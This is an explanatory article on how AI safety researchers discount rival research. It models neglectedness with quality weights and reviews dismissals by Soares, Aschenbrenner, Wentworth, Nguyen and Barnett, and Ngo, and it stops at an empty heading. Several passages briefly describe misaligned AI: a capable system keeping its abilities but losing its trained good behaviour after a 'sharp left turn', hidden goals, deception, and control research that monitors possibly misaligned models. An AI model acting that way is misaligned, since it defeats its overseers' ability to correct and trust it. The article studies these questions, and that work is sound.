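# Motivated reasoning when AI safety camps judge rival research worthless

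## What does it mean to count rival research as worth nothing?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. AI safety is the wider field, which also covers policy and safeguards against misaligned systems. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that it has roughly 600 full-time technical workers and another 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical jobs, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work for about 70 organisations.

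People in the field disagree about which research could keep very capable AI under human control, and some say that almost nobody works on the part of the problem that decides the outcome. Those who say this are implicitly deciding how much each colleague's work counts toward the total effort going into alignment, and they count the work they dismiss as zero or close to it. They seldom write these numbers down.

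### The main camps

A camp is a group of researchers and funders who share a research agenda or a view of how hard alignment is. Many people belong partly to two camps.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals and agency are. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists topics including decision theory, bounded rationality (how an agent with limited computing power should reason) and embedded agency (how an agent should reason about a world it is part of). People in this camp want results that hold at any level of capability, and they doubt that findings from today's models will hold for much stronger ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was long the best-known organization doing this work, but McAleese says its technical work ended in 2024 and now lists it under advocacy.

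Far more people do incremental work, which is alignment research on current models that is meant to carry over step by step to stronger ones. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes one example, pragmatic interpretability. Its practitioners have given up on fully reverse-engineering a model. They use lighter tools, such as probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) and steering vectors (adjustments to that activity that change behaviour), on concrete problems like detecting hidden goals.

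Evaluators test what models can and will do, such as whether a model can finish long tasks by itself or knows things that would help someone build a biological weapon. AI control researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and design monitoring and restrictions to keep it from doing serious harm. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) recorded a continuing turn from alignment towards control, one reader answered that this "seems like giving up". Outside these camps, many university researchers study topics such as robustness or algorithmic fairness without describing their work as alignment.

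The rows in McAleese's table add up to about 120 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 11 in AI control and 8 in agent foundations. These figures are rough. He put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people he counts at Anthropic are listed under interpretability. A commenter who noticed that his past estimates kept rising suggested that the true total could be 50 to 100% higher.

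### What a weight does to the sum

A problem is neglected when few people or dollars go towards it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calculates the good that one extra person does by multiplying three factors: scale (how much better the world would be with the problem solved), solvability (what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so each newcomer can do a little less good.

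The value of additional work in a field depends on how quickly returns diminish. In a 2015 post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt argued for a "law of logarithmic returns": in an area with many disparate problems, benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. One of his examples was new drug approvals in the United States, which had grown about linearly with time while resources grew exponentially.

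Let nᵢ be the number of people in group i, and let qᵢ be the group's quality weight, a number usually from 0 to 1 by which someone multiplies each researcher before counting them. The effective resources are

R = Σ qᵢnᵢ

and with logarithmic returns the value of the work is V·ln R, where V combines how much the problem matters and how readily it yields to effort. One more person of full weight raises R by one and the value by about V/R. A person of weight q adds about qV/R.

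Suppose an invented field has 20 people in the speaker's own camp, each at weight 1, and 500 others, each at weight w. If w is 1, R is 520 and the camp's next hire is worth V/520. If w is 0.1, R is 70 and the same hire looks 7.4 times as valuable. If w is 0, R is 20 and the hire looks 26 times as valuable. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, where two points stand for a factor of ten, a factor of 26 is almost three points. The whole increase comes from one judgement about colleagues, since the number of people in the field hasn't changed.

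The result is most sensitive to the average weight when that weight is just above zero. Suppose the speaker concedes that 20 of the 500 outsiders do fully relevant work and the other 480 do none. The average weight is then 0.04, R doubles to 40, and the factor drops from 26 to 13. Such a small weight has a large effect because outsiders outnumber the speaker's camp by 25 to one.

Large camps gain much less from this. If the 500 decide that the 20 do nothing useful, R falls from 520 to 500 and the next hire among the 500 looks 4% more valuable. On McAleese's figures, an agent foundations researcher who gives everyone else a weight of zero divides V by 8, while a neutral count would divide it by about 600, so the next hire in agent foundations looks about 75 times as valuable. An interpretability researcher who gives agent foundations zero gains about 1%. If a big camp benefits from dismissing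 a small one, for example by getting a larger share of the budget, the benefit has to come from something other than neglectedness.

The logarithm also does a good deal of the work, and there are reasons to doubt it for a field this young. Cotton-Barratt himself expected the law to fail at the very start and the very end of a field, and he cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in nascent ones. Funders do not always use it either. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell with a gentler curve, on which the value of the next dollar falls as 1/R^0.375 (a logarithm would give 1/R). Applied to the invented field, the gentler curves shrink the effect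 considerably:

| Weight on the 500 others | R | Next hire's value relative to w = 1, logarithmic | Square root | Exponent 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.04 | 40 | 13 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 20 | 26 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

A small R is not enough to show high marginal value on any of these curves, because problems differ in V. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* objects that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee more value from the next dollar in the more neglected area. With logarithmic returns, the next person adds more to a problem with 100 people and a V of 10 (10/100) than to a problem with 20 people and a V of 1 (1/20).

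### Narrowing the problem

A speaker can get the same factor of 26 without rating any colleague's work poorly, by defining the problem so narrowly that the 500 are working on something else. 80,000 Hours warns that, for causes in general, a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by defining it differently. For example, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health.

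Camps can draw the boundary of alignment research in different places because each has its own view of which hard problem is decisive. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists the core problems according to one "orthodox" view of the field and counts the agendas that could address each. It counts 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). A reader who thinks corrigibility is the real problem therefore sees a much emptier field than one who worries about values, even though neither has criticized anyone's research.

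R is 20 once the 500 are excluded, whatever the reason for excluding them. But a narrower definition of the problem should also change V. If doubling effort would solve only a fifth as much of the narrow problem as of the broad one, the factor of 26 falls to 5.2. If it would solve only 1/26 as much, the gain disappears. This correction should apply often, because a camp that claims to have found the hard problem usually expects progress on it to be difficult. The narrow problem also has the full scale of the broad one only if solving it would be enough to solve the broad one.

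Something similar happens with people who help by accident. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", by groups that consciously aim at a problem, and leaves out useful work done for other reasons. On ageing, for example, it credits most of the progress to biomedical research in general. It corrects for the omission under solvability, since doubling direct effort solves less when most of the useful work happens elsewhere. In the invented field, if the 500 outsiders count in full, doubling the insiders from 20 to 40 takes R from 520 to 540 and adds V·ln(540/520), or 0.038V. Shared among the 20 newcomers, that is V/530 each, close to the earlier V/520. Dividing by 20 while also assuming that the doubling adds V·ln 2, or 0.69V, ignores the outsiders and makes each newcomer look 18 times too valuable.

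### When zero is the right weight

Some research does deserve a weight of zero. A quality weight measures how much work contributes to a given problem, and most research contributes nothing to most problems. A count of malaria researchers, for example, leaves out people who study only asthma. If we can learn nothing about systems more capable than people from findings on current models, a count of effort on aligning such systems should leave out everyone who produces only those findings, however good their papers are. Likewise, theorems about idealised agents deserve a zero if no system anyone builds will be close enough to the idealisation for them to apply. Both arguments assume that results about one kind of system don't carry over to another, and either assumption could be true.

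Research that adds nothing to one part of a problem can still be essential to solving the whole. Suppose alignment requires both specifying the right goal and checking that a system has really adopted it. People who work on specification add nothing to checking, so someone counting the effort on checking is right to exclude them. Their work is still essential, because a way of checking is useless without a goal to check for. If the two lines of work were alternative ways to the same end, neglecting one would matter little as long as the other succeeded.

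The usual weights, which run from 0 to 1, also cannot represent harm. A critic who thinks some safety research mainly helps companies build stronger systems sooner would need to give it a negative weight.

### Motivated reasoning

People assign quality weights by judgment, not measurement, and the person judging usually belongs to one of the camps. That invites motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

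In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological research on motivated reasoning and separated two kinds of motive. People may want an accurate answer, whatever it is, or they may want a particular answer, which she called a directional goal. Both motives work by changing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use to answer a question. Students who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may then build a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They do not realise that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from two other psychologists.

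Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. This limit is probably loose when someone assigns a quality weight to rival research, because every alignment agenda has had disappointments to cite and there is no agreed measure of progress to weigh against them.

Kunda also describes an objection critics raised in the 1970s, that people can reach self-serving conclusions without wanting them to be true, because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. A researcher who joined the agent foundations camp because she thought work on current models was hopeless will naturally give that work a low weight, even if she has no personal stake in the judgment.

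### A published discount

Most people who discount other people's research don't say by how much. Leech (2020) put a number on the discount in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, although his purpose was to show that outsiders contribute more than insiders supposed. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Low head counts, such as 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, had helped convince him that this was the best cause to work on. He now thought these counts left out too much research by academics outside the movement.

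His model begins with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000, and multiplies it by the share of their work that bears on the long-term problem:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. With invented values of 80% for C, 5% for S and 10% for both overlaps, SR is 1.3%, or 1,170 people out of 90,000. Leech then assumed that a unit of adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at the problem, a discount he had set "very high" for the sake of argument. The resulting quality weight of 0.2 would leave 234 effective researchers in this example. For comparison,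 a review of 2019's safety research had covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the movement.

Leech concluded that academics might contribute about as much as the movement's own safety researchers, and warned readers not to trust the model's averages. The model multiplies both terms by SL, so a reader who thinks short-term work has no bearing on the long-term problem gets zero however many academics there are. Leech acknowledged that a sliding discount would be misguided if short-term and long-term problems were really separate classes.

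Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote the first reply. He put about 30% on Leech being roughly right and thought it more likely that outside work should be discounted further. He argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other goals will not help much with its core problems. He also thought Leech's evidence conflicted with the model, since Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions over two decades, then named two from inside the movement in a single year that seemed more important. Leech answered that the nine were only those he had happened across. Shlegeris put the movement's share of the value-weighted work at something like 70%, which he took to imply a discount much bigger than 80%. If Leech's weight of 0.2 made the movement's and outsiders' contributions equal, a 70 to 30 split would need a weight of about 0.09.

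The two men disagreed less than that exchange suggests. On Shlegeris's figures, academics still did 30% of the valuable work, so leaving them out would overstate the value of the next insider by a factor of about 1.4. If academics and insiders contributed equally, the factor would be 2. Both factors are far below 26, and Leech thought his result probably did not change the priority of AI safety, because the field was still tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

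The weight itself remained a matter of opinion. Another commenter would not rule out that a person's work becomes 10% less useful, or 98% less, if they do it without AI risk in mind. Leech agreed that weighting by value was better than weighting by head count, said he had used heads because they were easy to count, and asked whether anyone knew of a review of alignment contributions that could supply the values. He had ended the post by declaring a conflict of interest because, as a PhD student, he was one of the academics whose work he was valuing. Shlegeris, on the other side, was rating his own community's work.

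## Who has said that almost nobody works on the real problem?

Leech and Shlegeris disagreed about academics outside the movement, but the best-known dismissals concern people inside AI safety. Most of these appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum or on LessWrong, an older discussion site that many alignment researchers use. Other researchers replied there, so the objections appear alongside the claims.

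### The hard bits, 2022

In 2022 Nate Soares, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits" of alignment. He was thinking of what he calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI system starts to work well far outside the situations it trained on, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects this to happen one day, and he predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to the new situations but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not.

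His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they led to more descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand evolution, they didn't start eating and having sex to maximise their descendants, and they invented condoms.

For Soares, the hard problem is how to aim a very capable system at any goal and keep it aimed there through such a change. He compared this to mastering an ordinary scientific field, which people have done many times, and said that one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views was that he thought the problem extraordinarily difficult. He was pessimistic because he thought so few people were trying to solve it. His argument therefore depends more on the claim of neglect than it would if he thought the problem nearly impossible. He hoped his post would lead new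 researchers to attack the problem directly.

Soares wrote a follow-up, *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, to explain "why I think this problem is currently neglected". He went through other people's proposals in short imaginary dialogues with their proponents, asking whether each proposal would still work after the sharp left turn.

Soares thought several proposals assumed the problem away. One was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or training a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers can catch deception early. Soares objected that the main system's concepts might suddenly become unreadable to the reporting system, and that a reporter able to keep up would itself need to be aligned. He thought Owen Cotton-Barratt, who hoped to train AI systems to be truthful, was not engaging with the problem, because nobody knows how to keep a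 system truthful through the change. Eric Drexler's plan to split AI into many narrow services seemed to him to avoid the problem. He made a similar complaint about "a fairly straw version" of people with the technical intuitions of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, whom he imagined saying that developers should train carefully and hope for the best.

Soares cheered John Wentworth's proposal. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common, fairly objective format, which people could use to understand an alien mind's concepts and perhaps choose which ones an AI should pursue. Soares doubted that this would work but thought it would address the hard problem if it did. He then had the imaginary Wentworth admit to working mostly on something else.

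Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some proposals or reducing them to stupider versions of themselves. He also said that solving his problem was necessary but not sufficient, and he endorsed work on other real problems. His claim that almost nobody works on the real problem is therefore about one part of alignment, and it depends on his forecast of the sharp left turn, so someone who rejects the forecast has no reason to accept the claim.

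Soares had a stake in the claim. MIRI depended on donations, so a reader he convinced had a reason to fund or join its work on agent foundations. He also said he would be especially cursory about some MIRI researchers and associates, so agendas close to his own organisation got less scrutiny. But he went against that interest by fully endorsing more effort on interpretability, most of which happens elsewhere, and by singling out a plan from outside MIRI for praise. MIRI has since given up technical work, so the claim no longer helps it raise money for such work, though the claim still supports advocacy for slowing AI development.

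### Theory and incremental work dismissed together, 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in 2023 from a very different position. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and compared it with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He said that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for scalable alignment, meaning the alignment of systems that people can no longer supervise reliably. He added that barely anyone, even among the 300, was working on the core difficulties.

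Aschenbrenner illustrated the core difficulty with a model that proposes a complicated series of actions and computer code for running a business. The owner can't tell whether the plan breaks any laws because it is too complicated for a person to check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, so he expected it to fail once people can no longer rate the answers well. He said the labs planned to extend such methods as far as they would go and then use AI systems to help with supervision. He thought this was the closest thing to a plausible plan and found it embarrassing that nobody had a better one.

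He was at least as critical of theory. He was "really, really skeptical" that abstract work on decision theory, MIRI's speciality, would get anywhere. He respected Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but doubted that Christiano's mathematical programme would solve alignment, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment. He compared mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models, to making a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before somebody starts the reactor. He wanted researchers to identify methods that could work on superhuman systems and test them on current models, with budgets in the billions of dollars.

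Soares and Aschenbrenner agreed that almost nobody was working on the core of the problem, but they disagreed about what working on it would look like. The experiments on current models that Aschenbrenner favoured would have met Soares's test only if their results still held after the sharp left turn. Aschenbrenner didn't think anyone could solve alignment without working with real machine-learning systems. Their views that the field is nearly empty don't corroborate each other if they would fill it with different people.

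Aschenbrenner was arguing for money and talent for machine-learning work on alignment, and later that year he joined OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems. But he had publicly called the plan then favoured at OpenAI underwhelmingly unambitious. He also said he was glad all the existing work was happening, and thought the lack of progress so far was almost no evidence the problem was hard.

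### Streetlighting, 2024

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth wrote that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists were "streetlighting". The word comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argued that people in the field choose problems because they are easy, when they should choose the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

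In his 2024 post, Wentworth took it as given that almost nobody works on the real problem. He said that a full case would have to answer every researcher's defence of their own work and would run to hundreds of pages. For the arguments, he linked to his own earlier series and to Soares's follow-up post, so the 2024 claim is not independent of the 2022 one. Most of the post explains why researchers go astray, which he attributed to how the field selects and recruits people.

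Wentworth illustrated the work he was dismissing with Bob, an invented new researcher who spends a few months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Bob gets some small but tangible results and keeps going, but Wentworth thinks he has made no progress on any probable bottleneck. Wentworth's main exception was physicists, who he said tend to see ways to start when they understand the hard parts. He gave the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as examples, and added that theorists were not the only ones who could make headway.

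He recommended recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field, with more venues of its own. This would have brought more people into the sort of work he does. Writing the piece was also hard for him. He apologised in advance to the researchers he was describing, admitted that he was treating them unfairly, and told them they were not the intended audience. He also conceded that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, even if researchers chose them because they were easy.

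LessWrong users later reviewed the post as one of the notable posts of 2024. One reviewer voted it down, saying that Wentworth had got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. The reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation of tractable work, and that 80% of the post read like a person who prefers physics-style research complaining about other people's taste. Another reviewer voted it up and found much of it insightful, but rejected part of Wentworth's standard for judging the field, arguing that researchers with good taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem.

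### The list of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett went further than their predecessors in *PSA* by naming the groups they thought were working on the real problem. Their original title was "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment". They had recently talked to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent systems, and they wanted to correct that impression.

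The list in *PSA* is short:

- the Alignment Research Center, which they described as working on a research bet of Christiano's;
- "probably" Sequent, an organisation announced the day before;
- parts of Google DeepMind, for agent foundations and some work on debate;
- scattered people at universities or working independently;
- a line of question marks.

They said most of the rest of the field does indirect work, such as capability evaluations, risk assessment, control, policy and demonstrations. They thought research on understanding misalignment should perhaps partly count as direct work. They acknowledged that making current models behave well might help with the harder task, and that many people hope to use well-behaved models to align their successors. They said they were not calling any of this a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment.

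Commenters objected, and the two changed the title to "PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". In a note at the top, they called the old title "unnecessarily provocative". They weren't confident about where to draw the line but left the list as it was, because they thought the line's exact position mattered little to their point. Adding "directly" and "superintelligent" narrowed the claim considerably. The old title implied that most of the field does no alignment work, whereas someone who works on making current models more honest can accept the new one without thinking less of their own research.

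The most detailed objection came from a commenter who put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred, which was "fewer than you might think but still far from 'almost nobody.'" This commenter counted several kinds of research on current models, including:

- methods for supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to judge;
- the study of how training generalises, for example to honesty;
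- mechanistic interpretability;
- tests that try to provoke bad behaviour.

The commenter thought it would be a "definitional stretch" to say that incremental work isn't alignment, and suggested that building models with deliberate flaws and studying them might even be the best way to work on alignment.

In the same reply, the commenter praised ARC's work as some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, and said that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community all predictably underrate foundational research. Accepting the shorter list would have made ARC's work look more neglected, but the commenter rejected it and called it a huge mistake to think that incremental progress doesn't help.

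Neither side gave an exact count, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain. If the groups on the list employ 30 people (an invented figure) and "a few hundred" means 300, then with logarithmic returns the next recruit looks ten times as valuable on the lower count, unless progress on the narrower problem is also harder. But the commenter's count supports part of the point Nguyen and Barnett meant to make. If 300 of the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate do direct alignment work, nearly three-quarters of the field does something else.

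Other commenters criticized the criteria for including groups on the list. One asked why ARC's ambitious and speculative version of interpretability counted when work that builds on current interpretability did not. It seemed to this commenter that any contact with today's best models disqualified a researcher. Another pointed out that debate is not "indefinitely scalable", meaning that it isn't meant to work at every level of capability, and so saw no clear reason to include it and leave out similar work. The same commenter noted that aligning AI systems of any capability may be much harder than aligning the first superintelligent ones, and that the easier task might be enough if those first systems have time to work out how to align their successors.

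Some readers defended the distinction. One guessed that it rests on two ideas, that success with current models may be little evidence about superintelligent ones, and that people whose goal is to align current systems will drift towards methods that work only because the models are weak. This reader found the reasoning more persuasive than the critics did, and added that people inside AI companies probably have relevant private information, but also extra incentives. Another proposed calling much of the excluded work "meta-alignment", since it is supposed to help someone solve alignment later. Gavin had run into the same difficulty when compiling an earlier survey of the field's research agendas. He had planned to cover only alignment until people told him that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and less ambitious interpretability. He widened the survey to AGI safety,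 meaning work to make artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) safe by any technical means.

In the thread, people from CORAL and AE Studio wrote that they also worked on alignment, and someone from Geodesic Research said that the same observation had led them to found that organisation. Others asked about MIRI, Softmax, Owain Evans's research group and the teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A group benefits from being listed among the few who work on the real problem, and the people who write such a list may benefit from keeping it short.

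Nguyen and Barnett had no obvious stake of that kind, since their own work didn't count under their definition. They could still have had another kind of stake. If hardly anyone is solving alignment, then control, policy and slowing AI development become more urgent, and people who work on those have a motive to believe that. Nguyen and Barnett asked for no money and recommended no approach.

### Giving up the name, August 2026

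By 2026 Ngo, one of the people Soares had imagined arguing with in 2022, was more critical of the field than Soares had been. Ngo (2026) argued in *What just happened?* that the standards for what counts as "alignment research" had fallen so far that "it's time to give up on 'alignment research' as a rallying cry." He still thought the alignment problem was real and extremely important, and he thought most intellectual progress on it was coming from people close to the alignment community. But so much harmful and deceptive work was mixed in with the good work, in his view, that he could no longer defend promoting the field as a whole.

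Ngo argued that much of what people called alignment research had helped companies build powerful AI sooner. If so, that research should get a negative weight, whereas the streetlighting Wentworth described only wastes effort.

Ngo's main evidence is a history of three companies. OpenAI researchers presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Ngo says ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. DeepMind researchers used RLHF to build a chatbot called Sparrow and presented it as a way to improve alignment. Ngo says it became important for Gemini, the company's later commercial model. He thinks that even among alignment researchers at Anthropic, those trying to learn facts that generalise are far outnumbered by those whose work is hard to distinguish from making models more capable.

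He exempted agent foundations from his criticism, and he now hopes it can be used to align AI systems built from ordinary neural networks. He also praised the early interpretability work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic. In his view, research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. He urged readers to let people's honesty about the past guide whom they work for and fund, so his argument was partly about money. He was also promoting an alternative that he described as his own mission.

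Much of what he wrote could also be held against him. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he said that money, prestige and power were a large part of why he took the OpenAI job. He described his past self as sycophantic and admitted that he had downvoted a post critical of OpenAI because he was afraid of alienating the company. He criticised former colleagues by name. A commenter pointed out that the career he was criticising had brought him some of his audience and some of the resources that let him choose his own research.

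Ngo's account relies heavily on his own memory and on what colleagues told him, and he marks parts of it as only his understanding. After others showed him evidence against it, he withdrew his published accusation that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. People who were there can correct such details, but it would be much harder to settle whether these projects made the world worse. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad.

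### Dismissals of theory

People who prefer to work on current models have also dismissed rival research, though they seldom say that nobody is working on the real problem. An early example is Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which Ngo quotes at length. It said that most alignment research applied only to very specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was "rather speculative and theoretical". It argued that anyone who could address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Researchers used to have such an excuse, according to the paper, because nobody had built highly capable general-purpose models. Now that large language models existed, it said, a programme to make them helpful, honest and harmless might have the greatest chance of impact.

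Anthropic was founded to build such models, so the argument made its business and its safety research look like the same activity. Ngo thought it absurd to call building the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, a way of tackling alignment directly. In the company's favour, it was also paying for Olah's interpretability research, which had no immediate commercial use. The argument was only that the reason for relying on theory had gone, not that theory was worthless.

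A commenter on *PSA* wrote that theoretical alignment was "in a slump right now" because it had rested on the belief that building AGI would require fundamental insights into intelligence. The commenter thought this belief had proved false, because companies were building capable systems with huge amounts of data and computing power and very little theory. The commenter therefore expected alignment to develop by trial and error too, and good research to address narrow questions, such as whether people can tell that a model is going wrong by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

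A commenter who called ARC's methods "our methods" replied that not all theorists had made that bet. They quoted their own writing from ten years earlier, which said that AGI might come from large neural networks without any new ideas about how intelligence works, and that alignment researchers should focus most on this case. ARC intends its theory for language models like today's. The commenter accepted that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves, because current practical problems get closer to the long-term ones.

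The thread then turned to the history of science. One participant claimed that every major branch of science since at least the 18th century had grown from trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and that expecting AI to be different looked "quite silly". Others offered general relativity, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft as counterexamples. People on the empirical side replied that inventors had canned food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and had built steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. When challenged, the first participant corrected a claim about how little physicists understood before the first nuclear reactors. Another commenter suggested that theory matters most when people need to succeed on the first attempt, as many theorists think they will with superintelligent AI.

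Aschenbrenner also belongs on this side, given what he wrote about decision theory. These critics gain little by dismissing a camp as small as agent foundations, so they have more at stake in other questions, such as whether the public and funders accept that building and studying powerful models is safety work.

### Speakers and stakes

In the table below, a stake is anything a speaker or their organisation would gain if others believed the claim, whether or not that gain influenced what they wrote. The last column lists disadvantages to the speaker and statements that helped a rival.

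| Date | Speaker | Claim | Favoured approach | Stake in the claim | Interest against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic | Most alignment research is too specialised, too partial or too theoretical | Aligning general-purpose language models | Builds and sells such models | Also paid for interpretability research |
| 2022 | Soares | Nobody seems to be working on the hard bits | Ways to keep a system's goals fixed through a sudden gain in ability | Ran MIRI, a donor-funded home of agent foundations | Endorsed more interpretability; praised an outsider's plan |
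| 2023 | Aschenbrenner | Of about 300 researchers, barely any work on the core difficulty; abstract theory won't solve it | Machine-learning experiments on methods that could scale | Called for billions for such work; joined OpenAI's team later that year | Criticised the plan then favoured at OpenAI |
| December 2024 | Wentworth | The large majority of the field is streetlighting | Work on core problems by people with the skills of a physics postdoc | Wanted a separate community for research like his | Offended most of his colleagues; conceded that easy problems might be the right ones |
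| June 2026 | Nguyen and Barnett | Almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence | None recommended | A thin alignment effort strengthens the case for other safety work | Excluded their own work |
| June 2026 | A commenter on *PSA* | A few hundred people do direct alignment work | Both incremental and foundational work | None stated | A higher count makes ARC, which the commenter admires, look less neglected |
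| June 2026 | Another commenter on *PSA* | Theoretical alignment is in a slump and doesn't fit how AI is developing | Narrow experiments on current models | None stated | None stated |
| August 2026 | Ngo | "Alignment research" is too corrupted a label to promote | Agent foundations and other work aimed at deep understanding | Promoted his own alternative and advised readers on whom to fund | Criticised his own record, his former employers and former colleagues |

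## Can such a claim be self-serving and still be true?

Soares stood to gain if donors and recruits believed that nobody was working on the hard bits of alignment. That may help explain why he said it, but whether he was right depends on how AI systems behave and what other researchers were doing, not on MIRI's need for donations.

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he wrote that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". He also warned readers about their own motivated reasoning, since everyone has an incentive to disbelieve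 the book.

### Charges of motive work in both directions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the book for resting on theories that no observation could contradict. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote *PSA*.) The three run Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. On a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called its arguments reasonable but found the essay hard to read in good faith because the company makes its money by speeding AI up. The commenter would have been more open to the same arguments from researchers or philosophers without such a business.

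Another commenter replied that this logic "cuts both ways". The commenter said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. A third person answered that such salaries are ordinary in the AI industry, whereas Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

The thread then turned to what people had believed before money was involved. Barnett said he had argued against AI risk in hundreds of comments and posts since 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky wrote that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice, and that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind again. These histories make it less likely that the money produced the belief. They don't rule out other motives, such as loyalty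 to friends or to one's own past statements, and Barnett thought that social groups sway people far more than money does. Somebody else pointed out that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, so people may keep a belief they are attached to even when it harms them.

None of this was relevant to whether the book was right. The commenter who had brought up MIRI's salaries regretted that so many replies were about money and only one was about the essay's substance.

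A commenter in a different thread, about why expert forecasters and AI specialists disagree about the risk, objected to relying on motives because people can find them for either position. Someone can say that AI developers gain by exaggerating the danger, which makes their products sound powerful, or by playing it down, which protects their profits and reputation. People can tell similar stories about nuclear war or climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning exists and may explain part of the disagreement, but wanted further evidence before believing that it did.

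In alignment research, too, Soares and Anthropic took nearly opposite views of work on current models, and each had a stake. If a stake were enough to refute a claim, the claim that this work carries over to much stronger systems and the claim that it doesn't would both be false, which is impossible.

Even the two sides' choice of tone fits their interests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, Scott Alexander observed that incrementalists think a moderate message is better public relations, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of moderate messages. He wrote that both sides honestly hold their positions, and that both happen to find that their own message would persuade people.

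### What a motive does change

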